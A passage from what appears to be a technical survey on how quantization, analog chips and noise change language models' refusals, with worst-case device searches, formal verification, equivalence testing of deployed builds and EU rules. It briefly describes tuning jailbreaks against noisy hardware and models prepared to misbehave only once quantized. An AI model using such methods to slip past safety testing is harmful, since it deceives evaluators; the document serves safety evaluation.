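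Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions with 6.7% weight noise, but lowered the noise to 3.0% for reinforcement learning on mathematics. At 6.7%, the starting model often wrote nearly random text, so there were few good answers to reward. A refusal test on a chip in that state would mean little, because the model would rarely produce valid replies.

With adapters, the chip still holds the evaluated weights, apart from its errors, but the replies also depend on A and B, which are trained on new text. The instruction-following adapter was trained on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training on ordinary instructions can weaken refusals, so an adapter could have this effect even on a perfectly accurate chip.

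Operators can also swap adapters to give one chip different tasks, or replace an adapter to counter drift. Each adapter makes a new build, so a refusal test with one adapter doesn't cover the others. But a developer could also include refusals in an adapter's training text to correct a fault without reprogramming the chip.

### Protecting the sensitive parts

Other methods reduce the noise without retraining the model. In simulations by Büchel and colleagues, splitting each matrix into tiles of 512 by 512 weights, each with its own scale, raised the original Phi-3-mini's average accuracy under noise by 1.8 points. Methods from digital quantization may not help. Phi-3-mini lost 8 points to noise with its original weights, but 24 points after SpinQuant, one such method, was applied.

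The KV cache is harder to put on an analog chip than the weights, because the chip has to write new keys and values for every token, and each write brings new programming errors. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems*, simulated an analog KV cache with a noise model fitted to measurements of hundreds of chips. The language models didn't run on those chips.

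Average perplexity over nine models rose from 11.06 to 33.91. Most of the increase came from the two smallest models. Llama-3.2-1B went from 15.4 to 100.8 and Qwen3-0.6B from 12.4 to 81.0, while OLMo-7B rose only from 16.1 to 17.3.

Errors in the first few tokens did the most harm. Language models tend to put much of their attention on the first token when no other token is relevant, so an error there affects everything that follows. The most recent tokens were also sensitive to errors. Feng and colleagues therefore keep the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory and store the rest in analog memory. This reduced average perplexity to 11.95. In a simulation of a chip at 100°C, it raised Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K from 42.7% to 80.2% while using an estimated 3% more energy.

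This division could cause trouble for a chat model. Many operators put safety instructions in a system prompt at the start of the conversation, which can be hundreds of tokens long. Only the first 8 tokens would have lasting protection. After another 120 tokens of conversation, the model would read the rest of the instructions from noisy analog memory, as it would a harmful request in the middle of a long conversation.

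The model's perplexity was still 8% higher with the protected cache than with the digital one. In Xu and colleagues' digital tests, Yi-1.5-9B lost refusals when its perplexity rose by only 3%. Feng and colleagues report perplexity and accuracy but no refusal rates.

Protecting the stored keys and values doesn't remove errors that arose when an analog layer computed them. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian (2026) compared parts of several pretrained networks and found that the layers that compute queries, keys and values were the most sensitive to analog noise. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, were comparatively robust, and attention became more scattered in the higher layers. A designer could move the query, key and value layers to a digital processor, but the layers that matter most for accuracy may not matter most for refusals. Xu and colleagues found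 their critical layers by counting lost refusals, and the same test would work on a simulated analog chip.

### Measurements on sixteen flash chips

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used real analog hardware, a cluster of 16 chips that store weights in flash memory. The chips did the multiplications in the attention and feed-forward layers, and digital processors did everything else. They warn that the paper's diagrams shouldn't be taken to mean a complete model ran on the chips.

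The study compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many rounds. An ordinary model can't change a token once it is written, so a wrong token affects all later ones. A diffusion model can fill in high-confidence tokens first and leave the uncertain ones until it has more context.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

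| Model | Rounds | Digital | With analog chips | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | – | 74.8 | 51.2 | – |
| LLaDA-8B, diffusion | 64 | 38.1 | 22.7 | 0.73 |
| LLaDA-8B, diffusion | 128 | 64.2 | 50.3 | 1.42 |
| LLaDA-8B, diffusion | 256 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 2.81 |
| LLaDA-8B, diffusion | 512 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 5.58 |

With 512 rounds, the diffusion model lost 2.9 points on the analog chips, while Llama lost 23.6. A safety test of such a system would have to record the number of rounds, because it affected the result so much.

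Feng and colleagues conclude that diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as autoregressive models. They compared the noise levels at which each model's performance drops by 2%, a limit they call provisional. The factor of 3 comes from the 8-billion-parameter pair, where the limit was 0.09 for LLaDA and 0.03 for Llama. Both limits are well below the cluster's noise level of 0.15. That comparison isn't well controlled, because the models were trained differently and the prompts contained different numbers of worked examples. Two smaller pairs, matched in size and training, gave factors of 1.4 and about 2.

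The experiments don't show that repeated rounds help by averaging out the noise. The simulated weight errors stayed the same in every round, and drawing new ones each round instead gave no consistent benefit. Committing to a token later did help. When the researchers forced a 45-million-parameter model to fix a token in round 8 instead of round 0, a measure of later mismatches fell from 0.835 to 0.265.

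Late commitment could make refusals more stable too. A diffusion model could leave the opening of the reply blank until it had filled in the rest, so one changed token there would matter less. But it could also fill in harmful content first and then add an opening to match. The chip measurements cover mathematics and prediction loss but not refusals, jailbreaks or bias, so they don't show which happens more often. A developer who replaces an ordinary model with a diffusion model to suit the hardware can't carry over any of the old model's safety results.

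### Could noise block jailbreaks?

Some engineers hope that analog noise will protect networks against adversarial inputs. An attacker with access to a network's weights can calculate a small change to an input, such as a faint pattern in an image, that produces the wrong output. The attack may depend on fine details of the weights, which a chip's random errors alter.

The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks that an attacker has tuned to a particular model, such as a string of odd tokens found by automated search. This may partly explain why some of Peng and colleagues' altered models resisted jailbreaks better than the originals. But an attacker can tune the attack to the analog chip if they can send it prompts, and if they can't, they can simulate many noisy copies of the model and look for a string that works on most of them.

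Many jailbreaks rely on the meaning of the text, for example by presenting a harmful request as part of a story. They often work on several models, so they can't depend much on any one model's exact weights. Kaya's jailbreaks were of this general kind, and adding Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama-3.2-3B gave no protection against them.

Noise can also weaken refusals without an attack, as it did in the original Phi-3-mini and in most of Shahani and Scheutz's models. A model on an analog chip could therefore resist a tuned jailbreak and still answer harmful requests more often overall. To show that noise protects a chat model, a developer would have to test the same set of chips against direct requests, ordinary jailbreaks and attacks tuned to the noisy hardware.

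## Formal guarantees and worst-case devices

A test covers only the prompts and chips the tester chose. For medical devices or flight controls, engineers may want a proof that no input in a given range causes a failure, or a limit on how badly any chip that meets its specification can perform. Such a proof applies to one mathematical function, and both rounding and analog errors change that function.

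### When a decision must stay the same

As noted earlier, a decision can't change unless some option's score moves by at least half the margin m. If no logit differs by more than δ between the reference and a build, the two versions must therefore make the same decision whenever

m > 2δ

A refusal with a margin of 1.2 is certain to survive if δ is 0.5, because the margin can shrink by at most 1.0. If δ is 0.7, the margin could shrink by 1.4, so survival isn't guaranteed, but the refusal may still survive because both logits would have to move almost the full distance in the wrong directions to reverse it. Unlike the flip model, which estimates how often decisions change, this condition identifies decisions that can't change.

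The condition extends to whole replies if every token in a greedy reply has a margin above 2δ. The build then writes the same text, because each matching token gives both versions the same input for the next. A single near-tie breaks the guarantee, and most 128-token replies would contain at least one exact tie at the median rate that Felicio measured. The condition is therefore more useful for single decisions, such as a classifier's label.

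Anyone who can run the build on a prompt can read the answer directly, so the guarantee matters for prompts that nobody has tried and chips that nobody has made. For those, δ has to be a proven limit, not just the largest change found in a sample of prompts.

### Limits that grow with depth

The simplest way to prove a limit is to follow the error from layer to layer. Each layer has a gain, the largest factor by which it can magnify an error in its input. If the gain is 1.5 in each of 32 layers, the limit on an error that enters the first layer grows by a factor of

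1.5^32 ≈ 430,000

To guarantee a δ of 0.5, that error would have to be smaller than about 0.000001. Every layer also adds its own error. If each adds at most ε, the error at the end is at most about 860,000 · ε.

Real errors seldom grow this much, because an error would have to point in the worst direction for every layer in turn. Some amplification does occur, and *CorrectNet* (2022) attributes the accuracy loss in simulated analog networks to deviations that build up through the layers and that later layers can magnify. But the proven limit can be so far above the actual error that no decision has a large enough margin to satisfy the condition.

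### Proofs for quantized networks

Many verification tools treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed that these tools' conclusions can be wrong for a quantized version of the network. They studied robustness, meaning that no small change to an input alters the network's answer.

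Using more bits doesn't always bring a network's answers closer to those of the exact network. The number 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If a network answers "yes" above 0.3, the versions with one and three digits agree with the exact network, but the version with two doesn't. The researchers found the same pattern in a network that reads handwritten digits, where some images were safe from attack at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

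Their own tool turns every integer operation in the quantized network into a logical formula, and a solver looks for an input that breaks the property. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds for the build's actual arithmetic. They compared the results with those of Reluplex, a verifier for real-valued networks, on 244 images in which an attacker could change each pixel by one or two grey levels.

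| Bits | Correct without an attack | Robust in real arithmetic, vulnerable when quantized | Vulnerable in real arithmetic, robust when quantized | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

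Most of the 25% at 6 bits comes from images that the coarse network misclassified even without an attack. At 10 bits, the real-valued proof was wrong for two of the 244 images. It labeled one vulnerable image robust and one robust image vulnerable. A standard search for attacks missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images at 7 bits, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a network is robust.

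The same tool can prove limits on bias. For a network that predicts students' mathematics scores out of 100, Giacobbe and colleagues calculated the largest possible gap in predicted scores between two students who differ only in gender. This gap was 15 points at 10 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 22 at 6 bits. The average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

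The networks in these proofs are tiny. The digit network has 890 neurons and about 53,000 weights, while Llama-3.2-1B has roughly 20,000 times as many weights. On a network of 2,238 neurons, the tool succeeded at 6 bits but ran out of time on every image at 7 bits and above. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports a method several orders of magnitude faster. It also proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with network size.

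*QVIP* (2022) verifies quantized networks using integer linear programming. *CEG4N* (2022) makes verification part of quantization. It looks for the smallest bit widths, checks whether the quantized network is equivalent to the original, and uses any counterexample to revise its choice. A deployer can then know whether the two networks are equivalent on the inputs that the check covers.

A proof about a network that computes in integers can carry over between processors, because integer sums that don't overflow are the same in any order. Most 4-bit chat models don't benefit, because they still multiply in 16-bit floating point. A verifier also needs exact definitions of the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, and nobody has an exact definition of "harmful request" or "harmful reply".

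### Searching for the worst device

A guarantee for an analog chip design has to cover every combination of errors that its specification allows. When the possible errors are few, engineers can try them all. Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues did this for a digital accelerator in *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), fixing each channel in turn at each of its possible values. The worst single fault lowered a photograph classifier's accuracy by 10.8 points. Triplicating only the critical channels would keep the loss within 2 points and require 50% to 109% more operations, compared with 200% more for triplicating everything.

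Analog errors vary continuously, so nobody can try every combination. In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* (preprint, October 2026), Roy, Yoo and colleagues compared random sampling with a deliberate search. They simulated networks that predict fluid flow and pressure, in which light passing through lenses and a mask computes part of each of four layers. Each layer has eight adjustable errors, such as misalignment, defocus and crosstalk, so a device is defined by 32 error values, each within its tolerance.

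The random test drew 1,000 devices from the box. The search combined several methods. One kept a population of devices and recombined them to find worse ones. Another used the simulator's gradients to change all 32 errors in the direction that increased the network's error. The search chose its worst device using 64 examples, and the researchers measured that device's error on different examples.

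The table shows average errors, in percent, for networks trained on random devices from the box.

| Task | Device without deviations | Worst of 200 random devices | Device found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through porous material | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.96 |
| Swirling fluid | 14.4 | 15.0 | 26.1 |
| Pressure in a closed cavity | 0.93 | 1.38 | 3.04 |
| Heat exchanger | 0.35 | 0.44 | 1.18 |

In all 120 models, the search found a device worse than any of the 1,000 random ones. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst random device. For four of the models, the researchers drew 100,000 random devices, and still none was as bad as the one the search found. In 116 of the 120 models, the searched settings still gave a higher average error than the worst of 200 random devices after the researchers replaced the small random errors they had held fixed during the search.

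The devices on which the networks performed worst often looked better than average. In many of them, the light was well aligned and crosstalk was at its lowest. The networks had been trained on blurrier devices and may have adapted to the blur, so a tester who checked only the most degraded devices could miss the ones with the worst performance.

Roy and colleagues also tried to prove an upper limit on the worst error. When they shrank every tolerance to 0.5% of its original size, the proven limit was at most 9% above the largest error their search had found. At the full tolerances, it was more than 600 million times the largest error found. The search gives only a lower limit on the worst error, so the true value lies between that and the proven limit.

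All of these results come from simulations of a device that nobody built. The tolerances are representative values, not measurements, and the errors are in physical predictions rather than in decisions or refusals.

### Millions of separate errors

A memory chip can have a separate error in every weight, so a search for the worst case has far more combinations to choose from. In *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) allowed each weight in a simulated network to move by at most 0.03 and used gradient descent to find the combination of errors that caused the most wrong answers. The table compares accuracy, in percent, with the worst result from 100,000 random chips.

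| Network and task | No errors | Worst random chip | Chip found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.1 | 97.3 | 7.4 |
| ConvNet, small photographs | 85.3 | 60.1 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 95.1 | 88.8 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 71.6 | 66.4 | 0.1 |

The random test of LeNet took 900 minutes, and the search took 5.5. The worst LeNet's average confidence was 0.90 on its wrong answers and only 0.47 on its right ones, so a monitor that flags uncertain answers would have missed most of the failures.

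Random chips rarely come near such extremes because their errors mostly cancel. *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021) found that changes in a network's outputs under random device errors follow a bell curve. Roy and colleagues give a rough formula for the gap. If D independent errors contribute equally, the worst device exceeds the average error by about

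√(3D / (2 ln N))

times as much as the worst of N random devices does. With 32 errors and 1,000 devices, the factor is 2.6. With a million errors and 100,000 devices, it would be about 360. They offer the formula only as intuition, but it helps explain why the search did so much more damage in the memory chips.

### Would anyone ever make such a chip?

In the worst-case memory chip, a huge number of devices have errors of particular sizes and signs. If 1,000 errors had to have particular signs, and each sign were random, one chip in 10^301 would have them all. Many other combinations may be nearly as harmful, but the worst case could still be too rare ever to occur.

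In later work from the same group, *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026), Qin, Zheng and colleagues say that such extremes may be exceedingly rare and make a poor design target. They prefer a percentile, such as the accuracy that 99% of chips reach, and improve it by training with noise whose upper tail is cut off. The percentile is more useful than the worst case for a product whose occasional failure is tolerable.

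The objection is weaker when errors have a common cause. Suppose the worst case occurs only when every setting lies in a particular tenth of its range. With 32 independent settings, one device in 10^32 qualifies. If the four layers share the same eight settings, for example because their parts came from one batch, one in 100 million does. When Roy and colleagues tied the settings together in this way, the ratio of the error found by search to the worst error among 200 random devices fell to between 1.07 and 1.44. On two tasks, it fell mainly because random sampling found larger errors, while the error found by search hardly changed.

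Yield data, a manufacturer's measurements of many finished chips, can show how widely errors vary and which ones occur together. Roy and colleagues drew every setting uniformly and independently in their main test, and Yan and colleagues also assumed independent errors, but real chips may not fit either assumption. Yield data still can't exclude rare failures. If none of 1,000 devices is as bad as the one found by search, up to 0.37% of all devices, or 3,700 in a million, could still be that bad at 95% confidence.

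The limit of 0.03 in the memory-chip study comes from write-verify programming, the read-and-correct procedure that the IBM chip also uses. Without that limit, errors that follow a bell curve have no maximum, so the worst case is undefined. Tighter limits reduce the worst-case loss but make programming much slower. Yan and colleagues needed a limit of 0.009 for LeNet and 0.003 for ConvNet to keep that loss within 5 points.

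A faster method, SWIM, applies write-verify only to the weights that most affect the network's loss. According to slides from ASP-DAC, a chip-design conference, checking 10% of the devices is enough for accurate programming and makes it ten times faster. But the unchecked devices have no individual limit on their error, which weakens the worst-case claim. Even for the checked devices, the limit applies only at the time of programming, before drift changes the weights.

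Yan and colleagues suggest screening every programmed chip instead of a random sample. This works no matter how rare bad chips are, and a chip like their worst LeNet would fail within a few images. A chip that had normal accuracy but refused harmful requests less reliably would pass unless the screen included such requests.

The worst device for one measure may not be the worst for another. In 6 of 30 heat-exchanger models, the device with the largest overall error predicted average pressure better than the worst random device. When Roy and colleagues searched specifically for pressure errors, they found a device in every model with a larger pressure error than any of the 1,000 random ones. In 11 models, the device found by this search had a pressure error above 1%, while none of the random devices did.

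A search for unsafe chips would therefore have to target the refusal margin, which none of these studies did. A developer could run such a search on a simulated chip and add the prompts that flipped most easily to the screening test for real chips. The developer would still have to decide how many chips to test, and would have to repeat the test as the weights drift.

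## Testing a deployed model against its reference, and what rules require

Nobody can prove how a large chat model will behave on new hardware, so a deployer who wants to rely on the reference's safety results has to test the build. An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to this because its null hypothesis is that the build and the reference have the same rate, and rejecting that takes evidence. With very few prompts, the test will usually find no difference, even if the build has changed a great deal.

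An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the build differs from its reference. The deployer chooses a margin, the largest shift they would accept, and treats the build as equivalent only if the whole interval around the measured shift lies inside that margin. Kaya used a margin of 5 points in either direction and a 90% interval. By the judge model's labels, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B passed in the forced start, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points. By the human labels, the shift was also close to zero (+0.7 points), but there were too few labels to settle the question. The interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7 points, so the build didn't pass.

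### Setting up the comparison

A deployer could run a test much like Kaya's in six steps:

1. Before generating any replies, fix the margin, the prompts and a rule for what to do if the judge turns out to be unreliable.
2. Choose harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble them.
3. Run the same prompts on the reference, on the build and on a null, a version that should behave like the reference.
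4. Use the system prompt, chat template, temperature, cache format and length limit of the deployed service.
5. Shuffle the replies, hide which version wrote each one, and have a judge model label them. Then have people label every pair on which the judge's two labels differ, and a random sample of the rest.
6. Calculate the churn, the shift and its interval separately for each kind of prompt.

The best null depends on how the model generates text. If it samples, a second run of the reference measures how many labels change by chance. With greedy decoding on Kaya's software, a second run would have shown no churn, so an 8-bit build was more informative. If the null fails the equivalence test, the deployer should suspect the prompts, the judge or the settings before the build. However, an 8-bit null may not be neutral. One 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 2.8 points less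 often than its reference, a difference that was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Harmless prompts keep a deployer from mistaking general reluctance for safety, which would have been easy with Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build.

The random sample of pairs in step 5 needs to be large. In Kaya's main test, the judge labeled both replies harmless for 393 of Qwen2.5-3B's 562 prompts, and Kaya checked 25 of those pairs by hand. Each checked pair therefore stood for almost 16 prompts, so a single pair in which only one reply was actually harmful moved the estimated shift by 2.8 points. Reducing that effect to half a point would require checking about 140 pairs.

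Kaya had also decided in advance that the judge's agreement with the human labels had to reach 0.60 on kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The judge fell short for two of the three models, so Kaya gave the human labels priority in that test. Someone who sets such a rule after seeing the results can pick whichever labels favour the build.

Other methods have narrower uses. Kadadekar's screen of refusal wording can help decide which builds to test first, the diagnostic by Xu and colleagues locates a fault in the cache, and Kaya's matched random errors show whether a shift comes from a particular rounding error. Someone can prepare a model to pass at full precision and misbehave once quantized, so builds that involve third parties need their own test.

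### How many prompts

If the true shift is zero, the number of prompts an equivalence test needs is roughly

n = churn · (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval. The 1.282 gives an equivalent build an 80% chance of passing, with a 10% risk of missing the margin at each end. Churn appears in the formula because only flipped prompts add noise to a paired comparison.

| Churn | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
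|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 103 | 643 | 2,570 |
| 10% | 343 | 2,141 | 8,564 |
| 18% | 617 | 3,854 | 15,415 |

(The 103 is only a rough guide, because a test of that size would contain about three flips.)

Kaya's 4-bit builds had a churn of 8% to 18.5%, so a few hundred prompts are enough for a 5-point margin. With 100 prompts and 10% churn, a build couldn't pass even if its measured shift were zero, because the interval would extend 5.2 points each way. Kaya had too few prompts at first when checking whether a 16-bit model with the rounding error added reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift. On the first 150 prompts, the 16-bit copy shifted by 0.7 points and the real build by 4.7, a difference that could have been due to chance. On all 562 prompts, the 16-bit copy shifted by 4.8 points.

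Testing both models on the same prompts requires far fewer prompts than giving each model its own set. If the sets were separate and each model complied with 20% of its prompts, a 5-point margin would require about 1,100 prompts per model.

The number of prompts needed also depends on the build's true shift and on which tests it has to pass. A build with a true shift of 2 points is within a 5-point margin, but at 10% churn it needs about 685 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. If a build with no true shift has to pass on both harmful and harmless prompts, 343 of each give it only a 64% chance of passing both tests, and an 80% chance takes about 426 of each. A deployer who only wants to rule out a rise in harmful compliance can use a one-sided test with about 248 prompts, but that test wouldn't detect a build that refuses everything.

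The margin should depend on the reference model's rate. A margin of five percentage points may be reasonable for jailbreaks that succeed 40% of the time. If the reference model complies with 3% of harmful requests, the same margin would allow that rate to more than double.

New prompts improve an estimate of a model's overall refusal rate more than repeated replies to the same prompt. Anthropic (2026) reports in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful requests in a coding test, which ran each of 61 requests ten times. If the ten replies to a request were independent, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. If the model always gave the same answer to the same request, the standard error would be 4.7 points, because the other nine replies would add no information. Repeats are more useful when a deployer wants to know how often the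 model gives in to a particular dangerous request.

### Rare harms

If a build gives no harmful replies to n prompts, its true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 harmful requests about elections, and it responded safely to all of them. If these requests are a random sample of what users might send, up to 1% of such requests could still get an unsafe response. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 replies, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure. A single failure in n prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

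The bound applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample, so 30,000 blunt requests for bomb instructions would provide little information about jailbreaks. A tester can find failures faster by concentrating on prompts with a small refusal margin, but the resulting failure rate describes those prompts and not ordinary use.

### Testing a population of chips

For analog hardware, a deployer has to sample machines as well as prompts. A machine here means one complete set of programmed hardware, which for a large model may contain hundreds of chips. If 5% of all machines were bad, 59 randomly chosen ones would all pass only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59). So if 59 random machines all pass, the deployer can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of machines fail. Allowing one failure raises the number to 93, and showing that at most 1% fail takes 299 machines without a failure. A simulation of ten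 machines, like the one Büchel and colleagues ran, can only rule out failure rates above about 26%, even if all ten pass.

The test of each machine must also be precise enough that good machines pass. With 343 prompts, a machine identical to the reference has an 80% chance of passing, so if the results were independent, 59 such machines would all pass about twice in a million attempts. At 10% churn, raising that chance to 80% requires about 825 prompts per machine, or almost 49,000 replies in total for one kind of prompt.

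Those 59 machines should come from different production batches. Rewriting the weights on one machine 59 times would sample its programming errors but not the circuit differences between machines, which rewriting doesn't change.

One round of testing covers the machines at only one age and one temperature. Conductance drifts down by about the same percentage with every tenfold increase in time, so tests after one day, ten days and 100 days track the drift better than monthly tests. An operator who recalibrates the machine should test it just before, when the drift is greatest, and again afterwards, because recalibration makes it a new build. Tests should cover ordinary temperatures as well as extremes, since the worst devices in Roy and colleagues' simulations were often not the most degraded ones.

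### What a developer reports

Anthropic reports some safety results separately for Claude through the API, which other developers build on, and in its own chat service, which adds a system prompt. Models can rank differently in the two settings. In a test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing views less often than Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4% vs. 45.7%), but more often in the chat service (60.2% vs. 52.9%).

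The summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 don't specify a number format, serving software or type of processor. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip, and readers can't tell which one was used for a given result. The full system cards are longer, and Anthropic may keep internal records of the settings. But outsiders repeating a test on another service can't learn from the summaries which arithmetic the original test used.

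### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters would need over 200 trillion training tokens to reach that limit, far more than such models normally get. The extra duties therefore probably don't apply to most of the small models in the quantization audits.

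Providers can show they meet the duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They may also use another method, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The same overview lists 2 August 2025 as the date the rules took effect and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

None of the ten commitments in the Code's safety and security chapter mentions quantization or number formats. Several parts of the chapter could still apply to a quantized build:

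- Risk assessment should take foreseeable computing resources at inference time into account, because they can affect how well safeguards work.
- "Model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those in wide use. A 4-bit version that serves most customers would seem to qualify.
- The report that a provider sends to the EU's AI Office must describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ.
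- Evaluations should be reproducible, and one way to show this is to give the AI Office details of the computational environment.

The test conditions also have to resemble the intended use. In its summary of an appendix to the Code, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists settings an evaluator might adapt, such as computing time, tools and prompts. Precision isn't on the list, though the list only gives examples.

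Outside evaluators may never see the quantized version. The Code gives them access after release to the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards, but a quantized version is often neither. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes access to a model's logits and activations for tests before release. An evaluator with access to logits could measure refusal margins directly and estimate which refusals rounding might reverse.

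### What triggers a new assessment

Under the European Commission's Code, a provider makes a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies caused by further training, new tools or more computing power at inference. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Providers also update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exemption applies.

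Most of these examples describe changes that make a model more capable, while quantization usually makes it slightly less capable. A provider also needs grounds to believe that something has changed, and one that never tests its 4-bit build may have none. The Code requires each report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would fail. A provider could address this problem by listing a switch to weights below 8 bits, or to a rounded cache, as one of these conditions. It could also make the switch a trigger for the lighter evaluations that the Code requires throughout a model's life.

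A provider can avoid some of the work if it shows that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant light benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that releases three sizes of a model at once. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them.

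Anthropic reasons similarly under its own policy. It concluded that Sonnet 5.5 doesn't reach the policy's higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy because Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests, doesn't reach them.

This works better for capabilities than for refusals. A 4-bit build that scores below its reference on every capability test could still refuse far fewer harmful requests, as some AWQ and GPTQ builds did in Kadadekar's audit. Such results arguably make a loss of refusals foreseeable, but a provider that hasn't tested its own build could say it knows of no difference.

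### Builds made by someone else

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes safety behaviour. Plain rounding involves no training, and the hardware-aware training that doubled Llama-3.2-1B's over-refusal used less than 1% as much text as the original training.

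The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that the threshold applies only to these outside modifiers. Changes by the original developer count as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's duties extend to builds it makes itself. The developer's main obligation for an outsider's build is indirect. The Code requires its safeguards to be robust enough for the way it distributes the model, and a developer that publishes its weights can easily foresee that people will quantize them.

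### Rules for safety-critical hardware

Engineers who build electronics for cars, trains and factories assess the hardware as well as the software. Gambardella and colleagues list the main standards as IEC 61508 for industrial systems, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and the EN 50126 family for railways. Engineers analyse how each component can fail, what effect the failure has and whether the system would detect it. More critical applications must meet a higher level of safety.

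Their experiments show why the analysis has to cover the actual hardware. They simulated a fault in one of the processing units running an image classifier with 79.2% accuracy. Each unit computed two of the network's 64 channels in one layer. With the standard assignment of channels to units, the worst single fault reduced accuracy to 74.8%. If a particular pair of channels shared the faulty unit, accuracy fell to 66.9%. The weights and number format were the same in both cases, so testing the network alone couldn't have revealed the difference.

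In *The ethics of analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) discuss how the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses would apply to analog systems. They conclude that risk management would require more frequent checks and recalibration, and clear limits on where an analog system may operate. Its maker would also have to provide evidence that it stays stable as it ages and its surroundings change. For human oversight, operators would need simple tolerances and checks they can carry out on the spot, because two devices may behave differently. These are the researchers' interpretations of general requirements, not legal rules specific to analog chips.

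Kiener and colleagues also see an advantage in analog hardware, since a model that is hard to copy between machines is easier to contain. But this difficulty also makes the model harder to evaluate, because a tester can't copy the exact machine that users will have.

### Recording the configuration and the cost of testing

Ferrara proposes that every evaluation record the precision and configuration of the model tested. He says this small requirement would take little effort, which is true because the evaluator already knows the settings. He also wants developers to retest quantized builds for bias in open-ended writing, in more than one language. He advises against laws that prescribe a particular remedy, because one remedy, having the model reason before answering, helped only some of the models he tested.

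A record would have to be more specific than "4-bit". Ferrara's "4-bit" and "2-bit" builds averaged more bits per weight than their labels, so they were compressed less than the labels imply. Yet he writes that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Those factors may instead compare the builds with the 16-bit original. A useful record would include the measured bits per weight, the quantizer and its sample text, the cache format, the software versions, the processor and the chat template. For an analog machine, it would also need the programming date, the temperature and the last recalibration.

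A deployer can see from the recorded configuration that a build differs from the tested model, but not whether the difference matters. The objection to testing every build is cost. The Code partly addresses this objection by letting providers skip repeating earlier assessments that are still appropriate to the risks. People disagree about whether a full-precision assessment is still appropriate for a 4-bit build, and the conflicting audits suggest that this depends on the build.

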